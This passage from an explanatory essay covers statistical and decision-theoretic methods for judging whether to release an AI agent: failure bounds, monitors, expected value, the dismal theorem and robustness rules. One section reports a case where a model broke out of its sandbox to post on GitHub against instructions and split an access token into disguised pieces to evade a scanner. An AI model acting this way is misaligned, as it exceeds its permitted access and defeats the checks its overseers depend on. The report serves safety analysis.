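The same mathematics gives upper bounds that hold at every moment simultaneously, if the failure rate is constant. For the invented agent's 100,000 test runs without a failure, the ordinary 95% bound is 3 in 100,000. A bound that the company may check after every run can be as low as 3.7 in 100,000 if the company puts half the weight in its average on a rate of zero. If the company spreads the weight evenly over all rates from 0 to 1, the bound is 14.5 in 100,000, which is above the ceiling. The company must choose the weights before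 it sees the data.

The alarm would be slow to detect a change months after release, because the ratio keeps shrinking while the failure rate is normal. After a month, it would be far too small to recover quickly. The usual solution is to reset the ratio to 1 whenever it falls below 1. This keeps the alarm fast, but the 1-in-1,000 guarantee no longer covers the whole life of the service. With the settings above, the company should expect a false alarm about every four months. Raising the threshold to about 2,700 to 1 would reduce this to one a year and delay a true alarm by about an hour and a half.

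### Safety cases that change with the data

A dynamic safety case links its claims to measurements from live use, so that the developer can see when a claim no longer holds. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, use the example of an aircraft that steers itself along the runway while taxiing. Its safety target is to run off the side of the runway at most once in a million taxi operations. They turn this target into an indicator with a measured quantity, a threshold, and the amount of use over which to measure it.

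Accident counts are a weak indicator. An aircraft that leaves the runway at three times the permitted rate still has about a 20% chance of doing so no more than once in a million operations. Denney and Pai therefore also set indicators for the barriers that prevent accidents, such as how often the vision system fails to disengage when it should. Barriers fail more often than the whole system, so engineers can learn from those failures before an aircraft leaves the runway.

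A particular concern is what safety engineers call practical drift. To get more aircraft through an airport, operators might accept slightly larger steering errors in good weather. Nothing goes wrong, so they relax another limit. The incident-free record grows longer while the safety margin shrinks. An AI company might similarly let its agent skip more and more confirmations because customers find them annoying.

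The invented company could set indicators for the breaking points found in its stress test. Its claim no longer holds if 0.14% of runs are of a new kind that fails 5% of the time. At that share, it would receive about 470 runs of the new kind a day. If it could recognise them, it could measure their share to within about 10% of its value in a day, without waiting for serious failures. The earlier detector would not be accurate enough, because it wrongly flagged 1% of familiar runs.

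The developer also needs a rule for updating its confidence. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd and Heinemann (2026) split confidence in a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. They tested the method in a driving simulator with software that detects traffic cones. In design tests, the software found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001.

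In Herd and Heinemann's method, confidence rises gradually during driving while an indicator stays within its threshold and drops at once when it doesn't. They deliberately depart from Bayes' theorem, under which a single violation after a long clean record would barely lower confidence. They also let old evidence count for less if nothing has refreshed it. The prompt drop is a useful warning, but the resulting number is no longer a probability calculated from the data, so a developer can't compare it directly with a ceiling on the failure rate.

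### A model that failed in limited use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how limited use revealed failures that testing had missed. The company had given some staff access to a model trained to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, but this one often kept looking for a way out.

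In one task, the model was told to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service, but the public benchmark it was working on called for results to be posted on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted the results on GitHub. In another task, a scanner blocked it from using an access token, so it split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program ran.

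OpenAI paused access. It wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews a session as a whole and can pause it. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

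The report doesn't give the number of sessions or incidents, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from it. About 3,000 independent sessions without a serious circumvention would support an upper bound of 1 in 1,000, while 300 would support only 1 in 100. The case also had a consequence that a pause couldn't undo. OpenAI quickly closed the model's post on GitHub, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. That did little harm, but leaked customer data would have been just as hard to recall.

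The disguised token also shows how a monitor can become less effective without anyone changing it, since a scanner that works on one model may fail on a more persistent one. Suppose the invented company's monitor catches 90% of serious failures, and an update to the agent reduces this to 45% while doubling the true failure rate from 3 to 6 in 100,000. The company would count 2.7 failures per 100,000 runs before and after the update, so an alarm based on that count would not go off. To notice the change, the company has to measure the monitor's detection rate separately, for example by planting known failures in the log. With 100 planted failures a month, it could estimate a detection rate of 90% to within about 6 percentage points, but only for the kinds of failure it thought to plant.

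## Deciding by expected value

Monitoring starts only after release, so the hypothetical company has to decide whether to release its agent without knowing which failure rate it will face. One common rule is to pick the option with the highest expected value, which is the average of the possible results, weighted by probability.

The average has to cover uncertainty about the failure rate as well as chance. For n runs that are each worth v, with a cost of c for every serious failure:

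expected value = n × (v − c × expected failure rate).

The company finds the expected failure rate by multiplying each possible rate by its probability and adding the results. If a run is worth 1 unit and a serious failure loses 10,000, runs break even at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, which is the service's ceiling.

### Three options for the service

Suppose the company considers two possible failure rates for the first month, 3 in 100,000, which is the upper bound from testing, and 1 in 1,000, which could result from a shift in use. The company can release the agent to everyone, withhold it, or start with 500,000 runs and stop there if the rate is high.

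| Option | Rate is 3 in 100,000 | Rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | +7 million | −90 million |
| Staged release | +7 million | −4.5 million |
| Withholding | 0 | 0 |

In a full release, the 10 million runs are worth 10 million units. At the lower failure rate, 300 failures subtract 3 million units, and at the higher rate, 10,000 failures subtract 100 million. A staged release that stops early gains 500,000 units and loses 5 million to 500 failures.

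If π is the probability of the shift, full release has an expected value of 7(1 − π) − 90π million. This is better than withholding if π is below 7/97, or about 7%. Staged release is better than withholding if π is below 7/11.5, or about 61%. With a 20% chance of a shift, the expected value is −12.4 million for full release and +4.7 million for staged release.

The table uses an upper bound as the normal rate, which is a cautious choice. With a uniform prior, the expected rate after the company's clean test record is only about 1 in 100,000. Using that rate instead would raise the gain from full release to 9 million and its break-even probability to about 9%.

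### Counting benefits and pricing information

The expected-value rule counts the value lost by withholding, which a developer can ignore when only comparing a bound with a ceiling. If the chance of a shift is 1%, the company gives up about 6 million units by withholding instead of releasing fully, and about 6.9 million by withholding instead of releasing in stages.

Under the same rule, information is worth the amount it adds to the decision's expected value. Suppose the chance of a shift is 20% and the company can't release in stages. Its best option is then to withhold, which has a value of 0. If it could find out beforehand whether the shift would happen, it would release only in the 80% of cases without one, for an expected value of 5.6 million, so it should pay at most that much for a perfect forecast. If staged release is possible, the forecast is worth only 900,000, because the company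 can learn nearly as much from the first 500,000 runs.

More tests under the old conditions would help little with this decision. Even if they proved that the normal failure rate was zero, the break-even probability for full release would rise only from 7% to 10%. The company would do better to spend its money on learning how likely the shift is.

The company can start with a record of past shifts. Suppose it has seen no shift of this size in 12 months with an earlier product. Under a uniform prior, the chance of one next month is 1/14, or 7.1%, just below the break-even point of 7.2%. Full release would be worth about 70,000 units and staged release about 6.2 million. Under the Jeffreys prior, the chance would be 3.8% and full release would be worth 3.3 million. The value of full release therefore depends heavily on the prior, but staged release is better under both.

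### What the table assumes

The company needs to recognise the shift during the first 500,000 runs. Random variation is unlikely to obscure it, since the higher rate would produce about 500 failures by then, compared with 15 at the normal rate. But some failures, such as a small error in a customer's accounts, may take weeks to discover. If the company has a 10% chance of missing the shift and going on to the full month, the break-even probability for staged release drops from 61% to 35%.

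The shift may also come later, for example once the service is popular enough to attract attackers. If half of possible shifts came only after the first 500,000 runs, and the company had stopped watching by then, the break-even probability would be about 13.5%.

The table includes no loss from a staged release, but customers may have to wait. If that delay reduces value by 1 million units when the rate is normal, full release is best when the probability of a shift is below about 1.2%, staged release is best from there to 57%, and withholding is best above that.

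The result also depends on whose losses the company counts. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz observes that the people who bear most of the risk from AI do not make the decisions. Suppose the company bears only 1,000 of the 10,000 units lost in each failure and ignores the rest. Full release then breaks even at the higher failure rate and gains 9.7 million at the lower one, so at either rate it looks no worse to the company than withholding.

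Finally, every failure in the table causes the same loss. Suppose each month of use also had a 1 in 10 million chance of causing a disaster with a loss of 100 trillion units. The expected loss from the disaster would be 10 million units a month, more than the service's gain in a normal month. At 1 in 100 million, the expected loss would be 1 million and full release could still be worthwhile, but no feasible test campaign could distinguish those two probabilities.

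### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that the expected loss from some disasters may have no finite value, a result he called the dismal theorem. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) asks how much people should give up today for one extra unit of consumption in the future. The extra unit is worth more if they turn out to be poor. In the standard formula, its worth is proportional to C<sup>−η</sup>, where C is future consumption and η measures aversion to risk. With η at 2, a typical value, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much to people whose consumption has fallen to a tenth of its former level.

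Let y be the logarithm of future consumption, so that disasters are large negative values of y. The worth of an extra unit is then e<sup>−ηy</sup>, which grows exponentially as outcomes get worse. If y follows a normal curve with a known mean μ and a known standard deviation s, the average worth is finite:

average of e<sup>−ηy</sup> = e<sup>−ημ + η²s²/2</sup>.

In practice, an analyst has to estimate s from limited data. Weitzman gives each possible value of s a prior weight proportional to s<sup>−k</sup>, updates the weights on n observations, and uses them to average the normal curves. The result is a Student's t distribution, whose tail falls only as a power of the distance from the centre. A quantity that grows exponentially eventually outpaces any such fall, so its average is infinite. More data make the disasters less likely but never make the average finite.

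For the company's risk scores, averaging over two possible standard deviations raised the expected number of failures nearly sevenfold. The same effect is stronger under Weitzman's prior, which allows arbitrarily large standard deviations.

An infinite answer is no use to anyone making a decision, so Weitzman puts a floor under consumption at the point where society in effect dies. The floor depends on a number λ, which measures how much consumption people would want in return for accepting a small risk of that death. The formal theorem is that the average worth grows without limit as λ does. In his example, λ is 1,000 and there is a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life, so society should be willing to give up 83% of its consumption to avoid it. By the same formula, the answer is 33% if λ is 100 and 98% if λ is 10,000. He doubts that anyone can know λ to better than a factor of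 ten, so the answer is still unreliable even though the floor makes it finite.

Weitzman adds that the problem is much worse when the process is changing, because past data are then even less informative about the tail. He sees some value in learning and correcting course, as in a staged release, but notes that the climate responds to emissions over centuries. The invented company can stop its agent within hours but may not be able to undo the harm. Weitzman lists "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen other possible catastrophes, but considers climate change the most worrying.

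### Harm with no finite average

A developer can face the same difficulty even without a theory of utility, because the harm from a single failure may have a heavy tail. In an extreme-value model, the average harm is the scale divided by (1 − shape) when the shape parameter is below 1, and infinite when it is 1 or more. The table uses a scale of 10,000 units and shows what happens if the developer caps the largest possible loss.

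| Shape | Average harm, no cap | Capped at 10 million | Capped at 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.9 | 100,000 | 53,000 | 78,000 |
| 1 | infinite | 69,000 | 138,000 |
| 1.5 | infinite | 209,000 | 2.3 million |

With 300 failures a month, full release breaks even when the average loss per failure is about 33,000 units. Without a cap, the average reaches this level at a shape of 0.7, well below the shape at which it becomes infinite. Raising the cap a thousandfold only doubles the average at a shape of 1, but increases it elevenfold at a shape of 1.5.

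The company can't tell from past losses whether the average loss is infinite, because any list of actual losses has a finite average. It has also seen no serious failures, so it has no losses from which to estimate the shape of their distribution.

### How far the criticisms succeed

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, argued in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he distinguishes two ways extreme events can dominate a decision. Suppose a city decides how far from a fault line people may build. It plans for the worst earthquake in 100 years, then in 1,000, then in 10,000. Under weak tail dominance, the required distance grows but settles at some value. Under strong tail dominance, which the dismal theorem describes, the distance keeps growing, so there is no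 best policy.

A heavy tail alone does not produce the strong kind, in which the average is infinite. If the chance that consumption falls below a small fraction c is proportional to c<sup>k</sup>, Nordhaus's condition is roughly that η exceeds k + 1. To estimate k, he collected falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. All the disasters together gave a k of about 4.2. He takes 3 as a representative value, so η would have to be at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe.

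His own figures are less reassuring about the extreme tail. For falls of more than 70%, the estimate of k is only 2.4, give or take 0.75, and the most extreme data all come from Liberia. A history of wars and price shocks is also weak evidence about a kind of disaster that has never happened.

Nordhaus also proposes an upper limit on the uncertain parameter, using ice-core records to argue that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by no more than about 12°C. Weitzman had anticipated this reply and answered that a limit on temperature doesn't limit the damage. Similarly, if the invented company limits its agent to 100 actions per run, the worst action could still cost just as much, whereas a payment cap would limit the loss directly.

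Another criticism is that the theorem doesn't compare policies. As Nordhaus notes, if no policy can prevent the worst asteroid strikes, their enormous expected harm doesn't affect which policy is best. Likewise, an AI developer should count only the harm that its own release would add. A company might argue that its release adds little harm because a competitor would sell much the same agent anyway. That may sometimes be true, but developers have an interest in believing it, so a reviewer should ask for evidence.

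Millner (2013) reviews the debate in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*. He agrees that Weitzman's result depends on Weitzman's choice of prior, and that another standard choice would give a thin tail. But he thinks the result survives in a broader form. If no policy can prevent catastrophe with certainty, expected welfare can be infinitely bad under every policy. With a standard damage formula and a heavy-tailed forecast of warming, this happens once η reaches 1.5. The standard formulas also leave people with some consumption even at temperatures they couldn't survive. If there is any chance that consumption falls to zero, an η of 1 is enough to make expected welfare infinitely bad.

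Millner finds the objection to the utility function more convincing. Nordhaus had pointed out that Weitzman's function, without a floor, implies that society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a strike were 1 in 10<sup>20</sup>. If the harm from the worst outcome is finite, sufficiently unlikely events can't change which policy is best. For the invented service, suppose no disaster could do more than 100 trillion units of harm. Full release gains 7 million units a month at the normal rate, so a chance of disaster below 7 in 100 million a month could not make full release worse than withholding.

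The bound gives the company a definite probability to argue about, but it is far too small to test. The company also has to justify the figure of 100 trillion. Millner says that how to value a catastrophe is an ethical question that economists have neglected. He shows that a society's total welfare can be infinitely bad even if no individual's is, because a tiny minority may be extremely averse to risk. The usual calculation also averages over whoever is alive, which is a strange way to value an event that kills most people.

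Weitzman (2011) later said that he was more committed to his basic ideas than to the particular mathematics. The weaker claim matters most for a safety case, namely that expected loss can depend mainly on events nobody has observed even when that loss is finite.

### Judgements presented as measurements

Probabilities for the most extreme harms from AI come from people's judgement, and they vary widely. The Irish Times reports one forecast of a 30.5% chance that AI kills most of humanity by 2200, and another of a 0.38% chance that it causes extinction by 2100. Those forecasts cover different events and dates, but researchers also disagree when they answer the same question. In a December 2024 survey cited in Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a quarter of researchers put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25%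 or more.

The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that these probabilities give vague intuitions "a facade of quantification". People trust numbers because most published probabilities come from a tested method, but these don't. Forecasters often start from the past frequency of similar events. The original version, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, considers animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that cause mass deaths, and finds none of them similar enough. The essay adds that governments owe the public an explanation for costly policies, and a guess alone can't provide one.

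The usual reply is that every decision implies a probability. If the invented company chooses full release over withholding, it acts as if the chance of a shift were below about 7%. If it refuses to state a number, it still relies on one that reviewers can't challenge. Hegemon's *We’re all going to die?*, an article by a political scientist, accepts such numbers as long as readers understand them as degrees of confidence, not as odds like those of a lottery.

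This reply assumes that a rational person already follows the expected-value rule. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and one with an unknown mix of the two. Many people prefer to bet on the known urn whichever colour wins. No single probability explains this, because they would have to believe that red and black each have less than a 50% chance in the unknown urn, and the two chances must add up to 100%. Millner explains that strict Bayesians consider such choices irrational, while others conclude that expected value is suitable only when the probabilities are known. Other decision rules try to avoid using a single probability.

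The exact probability hardly matters for some decisions. A comment on Hanania's article argues that the response should be much the same whether the chance of extinction is 2% or 17%. If the invented service had a 2% or 17% chance of a shift, staged release would be the best option in either case. If the company could only release fully or withhold, it should release at 2% and withhold at 17%. Disagreement about the probability therefore matters most when a developer can't start small or can't reverse the harm, as with the worst catastrophes.

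A developer can make its judgement easier to check by breaking it into steps. Breakthrough Journal, whose editors are sceptical of extinction estimates, calls for analysts to examine the pathways to catastrophe and the assumptions behind the numbers. For example, the developer might put the chance of attracting a new kind of customer next month at 30%, the chance that their tasks are much riskier at 50%, and the chance that its controls fail to stop those tasks at 40%. The product is 6%, just low enough for full release. If each estimate were a fifth higher, the product would be about 10%, which is too high. Reviewers can at least question each step, and the developer can test its controls.

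Forecasters can also build a track record by predicting smaller losses. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project, involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI causes losses of various sizes. These range from a billion pounds or a thousand lives to a tenth of the world's population. Researchers can check forecasts of the smaller losses within a few years. A forecaster with a good record on those would deserve more trust, but would still have to assume how quickly the probability falls as the losses grow.

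## Deciding by robustness, precaution and fragility

Studies of climate change rarely agree on how likely each outcome is, so Kunreuther, Heal and colleagues (2012) argue in *Risk Management and Climate Change* that analysts cannot compare climate policies effectively by expected value alone. Reviewers of an AI safety case may disagree just as much about how likely use is to shift. A robust decision stays acceptable across a range of probability distributions, not only the estimated one, and several rules are designed to find such decisions.

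The rules can lead to different choices even in a simple decision table. For the hypothetical service, full release gains 7 million units at the tested failure rate and loses 90 million after a shift. Staged release gains 7 million in the first case and loses 4.5 million in the second, and withholding gives zero in both.

### Judging each option by its worst case

Maxmin expected utility picks the option with the best worst case. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, let the decision maker hold a set C of probability distributions instead of a single one. If u(x) is the value of an option in situation x, then:

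value of an option = minimum, over all P in C, of Σ P(x) × u(x).

Suppose the company will not rule out any probability of a shift, from 0 to 100%. The worst expected values are then −90 million for full release, −4.5 million for staged release and 0 for withholding, so under the rule the company withholds the agent. It would do so even if a staged release could lose only one unit, however much it might gain.

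The company may have evidence for a smaller set of probabilities. In the earlier example, 12 months without a shift gave a 95% upper bound of 22% on the chance of one next month. If C runs only from 0 to 22%, the worst expected value is about +4.5 million for staged release and −14 million for full release, so a company following the rule would choose staged release. It would withhold release only if the set included probabilities above 61%.

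Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the rule from conditions on a person's preferences. One condition, uncertainty aversion, can be illustrated with Ellsberg's urn, which holds an unknown mix of red and black balls. If someone values a bet on red and a bet on black equally, the condition requires them to like flipping a coin to choose the colour at least as much as either bet. The coin flip gives them a 50% chance of winning whatever the mix is. Another condition requires that someone who prefers one option to another still prefers it when a coin flip might replace whichever they choose with the same fixed result.

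Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that anyone who meets these conditions and a few standard ones acts as if applying the formula to some set C. The set is inferred from the person's choices, so the company can't use the theorem to determine which probabilities its evidence excludes.

Maxmin also gives implausible distributions no less weight than plausible ones. In *Climate policies under climate model uncertainty*, Van der Ploeg and Rezai compare three well-known climate models with a fourth that represents President Trump's scepticism about climate change, then derive policies by maxmin and other rules. Under maxmin, any model the analyst includes can determine the decision alone if it gives the worst result.

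### Minimising regret

Minimax regret, which goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951, compares each option with what the company would have done if it had known the failure rate:

regret of an option in situation x = best value available in x − value of the option in x.

The rule picks the option with the smallest maximum regret. The table gives the regrets in millions of units.

| Option | Regret at the tested rate | Regret after a shift | Largest regret |
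|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Staged release | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Withholding | 7 | 0 | 7 |

Staged release has the smallest maximum regret. Withholding does worse than under maxmin because regret includes the 7 million units that the company would give up by withholding if no shift occurred.

The choice depends on the size of the first stage. Each run in that stage loses 9 units on average after a shift, so a stage of more than about 780,000 runs would have a maximum regret above 7 million, and the company would withhold. The company can calculate this without knowing the probability of a shift, but it needs to know how bad a shift could be. If the shifted failure rate were 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000, the first 500,000 runs would lose 9.5 million, and the company would again withhold under the rule.

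Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change which option has the lowest maximum regret. Suppose the company could instead sell a service staffed by people, which would earn 3 million if failures put customers off AI agents and lose 10 million otherwise. The best value after a shift would then be 3 million, so the maximum regret of staged release would rise to 7.5 million while that of withholding stayed at 7 million. The company wouldn't choose the service, whose maximum regret is 17 million, but having it available would make the company switch from staged release to withholding. Maxmin doesn't have this problem, because an option's worst outcome doesn't depend on which other options are available.

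### Info-gap robustness

Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed info-gap theory for cases where nobody can say how wrong an estimate might be. Ben-Haim (2012), in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, distinguishes between seeking the best predicted outcome and seeking one that is good enough. The second approach, robust satisficing, starts with a minimum acceptable result and favours the option that still achieves it under the largest error in the estimate:

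robustness of an option = largest α for which every u in U(α) gives at least the minimum result.

Here u is the uncertain quantity, and U(α) is the set of values within a distance α of the estimate. Suppose the invented company can't accept a result worse than −5 million, and its estimated failure rate is 3 in 100,000. Full release meets the requirement up to a rate of 15 in 100,000, which is five times the estimate. Staged release meets it up to about 110 in 100,000, nearly 37 times the estimate.

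Withholding meets this requirement at any failure rate, so the company needs a second requirement to justify releasing anything. It might require a gain of at least 5 million if the estimate is correct. Withholding can't provide that gain, and staged release is the more robust of the two options that can.

Ben-Haim argues for the method partly from the limits of prediction. People change their behaviour when they learn something new, and nobody can know today what they will discover tomorrow, so laws of behaviour inferred from the past may stop holding. An attacker's next technique against an AI agent is such a discovery. Ben-Haim adds that a probability model is especially likely to be wrong about the rare events that matter most, so using it to maximise expected value can be as fragile as relying on any other forecast.

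The preferred option can change with the requirement. Suppose, as before, that the delay in a staged release costs 1 million units at the tested rate. If the company requires earnings of at least 6.5 million, staged release falls short even when the estimate is right, while full release meets the requirement at failure rates up to 3.5 in 100,000. The rule therefore recommends full release. The possible loss of 90 million doesn't affect the recommendation because a result far below the requirement counts the same as one just below it, which seems a serious weakness for a safety decision.

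Sniedovich (2012), in *Fooled by Local Robustness*, objects that info-gap measures robustness only around the estimate. He considers it unsuitable for the conditions it is meant for, where the estimate is poor and the range of possible values is vast. Suppose the invented company's monitor stops the service after 500,000 runs if the failure rate is above 3 in 10,000, but misses smaller rises. Losses then exceed 5 million at rates between 1.5 and 3 in 10,000, but are acceptable again between 3 and 11 in 10,000 because the monitor stops the service. Info-gap gives this option the same robustness as full release without a monitor, where losses exceed 5 million at every rate above 1.5 in 10,000.

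Ben-Haim (2010) had already answered the charge that the method is local. The sets U(α) expand without limit, and the analyst examines how wrong the estimate could be instead of assuming it is right. This is a fair reply to the objection that the method relies too heavily on its estimate, but it doesn't help with the monitor, because the search stops at the first failure rate that breaks the requirement and never reaches the acceptable rates beyond it.

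Ben-Haim also cites theorems showing that, under specific conditions, the more robust option is more likely to succeed, even when the probabilities are unknown. This holds for the original comparison because staged release keeps losses within 5 million at every rate where full release does, and at others too. It is therefore at least as likely to succeed under any distribution of rates. The option with the monitor is also at least as likely to succeed as full release without one, but the monitored option's robustness score doesn't reflect this.

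Researchers also dispute whether the method is new. *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* presents theorems to show that it is a simple case of the maximin rule, which Abraham Wald had introduced decades earlier. Ben-Haim accepts that an observer can always describe a robust choice as a maximin choice by assuming a suitable range of uncertainty. He replies that someone who doesn't know the range can't apply maximin, but may still know the worst result they can accept. In practice, a developer's choice between the two methods depends on whether it can justify a range of uncertainty or a worst acceptable result.

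### A test on a polluted lake

Analysts can also compare strategies by simulating many possible futures rather than starting from a best estimate of the future. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes robust decision making, in which analysts run each strategy under many sets of assumptions, find the conditions in which it fails, and look for changes that would make it fail less often.

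Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, compared this approach with expected utility and the precautionary principle on one problem. A village wants economic development, which adds phosphorus to a clear lake. If the concentration passes a threshold, the lake turns cloudy and starts to recycle phosphorus from within. In their model, with the main values filled in, the concentration X changes each year as follows:

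next year's X = 0.2 × X + natural inflow + pollution, plus 0.25 if X has reached the threshold.

The natural inflow varies at random around 0.1. The village gains 1 unit of utility for each unit of pollution it allows, but loses 10 units for each year the lake is cloudy. The village doesn't know the threshold, and its measurements are informative mainly when the lake is close to the threshold. A strategy consists of a starting level of pollution, a limit on each year's increase, and a safety margin below the estimated threshold.

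The damage may be permanent. With average inflow and no pollution, a cloudy lake settles at a concentration of (0.25 + 0.1) ÷ 0.8, or about 0.44. The lake then recovers if the threshold is 0.6, but stays cloudy if it is 0.3, even after the village stops polluting.

Lempert and Collins used three definitions of a robust strategy: it gives up some expected performance to depend less on assumptions, it performs acceptably across a wide range of futures, or it keeps options open. All three led to similar strategies. Robust strategies could be preferable to the one with the highest expected utility when the uncertainty was deep enough and there were enough alternatives. They concluded that robust methods capture the spirit of the precautionary principle while addressing some of its shortcomings.

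For the first definition, they combined two regrets, one under the best-guess distribution and one under the worst:

weighted regret = z × regret under the best guess + (1 − z) × regret under the worst case.

If z is 1, the village trusts the best guess completely, and the ranking is the same as under expected utility. If z is 0, it considers only the worst case.

*Lab 4* (2025), an exercise for the university course ENGS 199.20, re-runs the model with two strategies, one that is optimal if the threshold is probably near 0.8 and a much more cautious one. If the threshold is 0.9, the optimal strategy is worth 15 units over a century and the cautious one 7. If it is 0.3, they are worth −311 and −17. The village should therefore follow the optimal strategy only if it considers a threshold of 0.9 at least 37 times as likely as one of 0.3.

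These numbers are only a rough guide to the original study, because the course couldn't reproduce all of the study's results and took the cautious strategy's settings from a chart. The comparison also leaves out the intermediate strategies that the benefit of robustness depends on. Earlier work on the lake supports the same conclusion, however. According to the bibliography in *The Lake Problem*, Peterson, Carpenter and Brock showed in 2003 that maximising expected utility can make the lake collapse periodically when people are uncertain about its threshold.

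An AI company that learns of a shift in risk only by counting serious failures is in a similar position to the village. If the harm is reversible, a small first stage of release limits how much of it occurs before the company learns of the shift.

### Precaution and its costs

The precautionary principle has weak and strong versions. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) sets out a weak one from the 1992 UN climate convention, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone precautions against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Under this version, the invented company couldn't use its uncertainty about a shift to justify having no controls, but it could still choose a staged release. A strong version forbids an activity until someone shows that it is safe, so the company would have to withhold the agent.

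The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because precautions also carry risks and the principle would forbid them too. Suppose that without the agent, the company's customers would rely on staff who make a serious mistake in 5 of every 100,000 tasks. Withholding the agent would then lead to 500 serious failures a month, compared with 300 at the agent's tested rate. If the company counts failures by staff as losses, the probability of a shift above which withholding is better rises from 7% to 12% compared with full release, and from 61% to 74% compared with staged release.

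According to a report by the US National Academies, cautious assumptions in risk assessment protect people only under certain conditions. One is that removing the suspected hazard creates no significant new risks. The protection also requires that the people who set the standards do not compensate for the caution. If reviewers know that a developer has multiplied its estimated failure rate by five to be safe, they may raise the maximum rate they allow.

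*Responsible precautions for uncertain environmental risks* (2019) attributes much of the pressure for regulation to publicised threats, many of them improbable. A single widely reported failure might therefore lead a company to withdraw a service that is safer than its alternatives. But publicity can also draw attention to a real risk that the service's developers had neglected, so it is a poor guide to how serious a risk is.

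Precaution can instead rest on comparing the harm from two kinds of error. According to the National Academies, Talbot Page argued in 1978 that society should weigh the harm from wrongly declaring something safe against the harm from a false alarm. For full release, this gives the same 7% break-even point as the expected-value rule, so the company still has to estimate a probability.

### Limiting exposure

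Taleb and his co-authors propose a fragility heuristic that tests how fast harm grows as conditions worsen, without requiring the probability of those conditions. A developer may have no idea how likely an attack is, but it knows how many runs it allows, how much money its agent can move, and whether staff can reverse an action. On this view, the developer should reduce its exposure instead of trying to estimate a tail probability from data that can't support the estimate.

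The invented company could switch its agent off after the 500th serious failure in a month. It expects 300 at the tested rate, and would almost never see 500 by chance. If each failure costs at most 10,000 units, the company can't lose more than 5 million in a month, whatever the failure rate. If 1 run in 100 failed, a staged release without this rule would lose 49.5 million in its first 500,000 runs.

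The limit holds only if the company notices each failure at once. At a rate of 1 in 100, a one-day delay would allow about 3,300 more failures, costing 33 million units. If a shared flaw affects 2,000 runs already under way, the company can't stop at the 500th. It also has to enforce the limit of 10,000 units per failure, for instance by capping each payment.

In a 2014 paper on the precautionary principle, Taleb and four co-authors reserve precaution for harm that is irreversible and can spread through a whole system, and accept ordinary risk management for harm that stays local. Their main reason is that small risks of ruin accumulate with repeated exposure. A service with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing ruin each month has a 1.2% chance of doing so over ten years. If a hundred independent services each carry that risk, the chance that at least one causes ruin over the same period is about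 70%.

Expected value can hide this danger. Suppose a company has a 1% chance of going bankrupt each month and otherwise grows by 10%. Its expected size grows by 8.9% a month, but the chance that it still exists after ten years is only 30%. The average stays high because the few companies that survive become enormous. An investor may be able to insure or diversify against one bankruptcy, but nobody can diversify against the end of a society.

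Under this approach, the company could release the hypothetical service with a limit on recoverable losses. It would also remove any tool that could let the agent cause a catastrophe, even if the expected gain from keeping the tool looked large.

Deciding what counts as possible ruin requires a judgement about probability. Almost any action might contribute to a catastrophe, so a rule against every conceivable route to ruin would forbid almost everything. Taleb and his co-authors apply the precautionary principle to genetically modified crops but not to nuclear power on a limited scale. The disagreement about the crops is mostly over whether the harm could really spread through ecosystems and prove irreversible, which is partly a question of probability. The company can avoid naming an exact figure, but it has to decide which routes to ruin are credible enough to block.

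### Between expected value and the worst case

Smooth ambiguity aversion lets a decision maker use probabilities without relying on them fully. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji introduced it in 2005. The decision maker gives each possible model of the world a probability μ, calculates the expected value V of an option under each model, and then applies a function φ before averaging:

score of an option = Σ μ × φ(V), over all models.

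This is the expected-value rule when φ is a straight line, but when φ is concave, models that predict bad outcomes get more weight than their probability alone would give them. Van der Ploeg (2017) applies the idea to a carbon price for policymakers who give some weight to a standard climate model and some to the views of climate deniers. These policymakers can be averse to uncertainty about which model is right, separately from their attitude to ordinary risk.

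For the invented company, each failure rate can serve as a model. A common function is φ(V) = −e<sup>−θV</sup>, where θ sets the strength of the aversion and V is in millions of units. The table shows how low the probability of a shift must be for each kind of release to be better than withholding.

| θ | Staged release | Full release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (expected value) | 61% | 7.2% |
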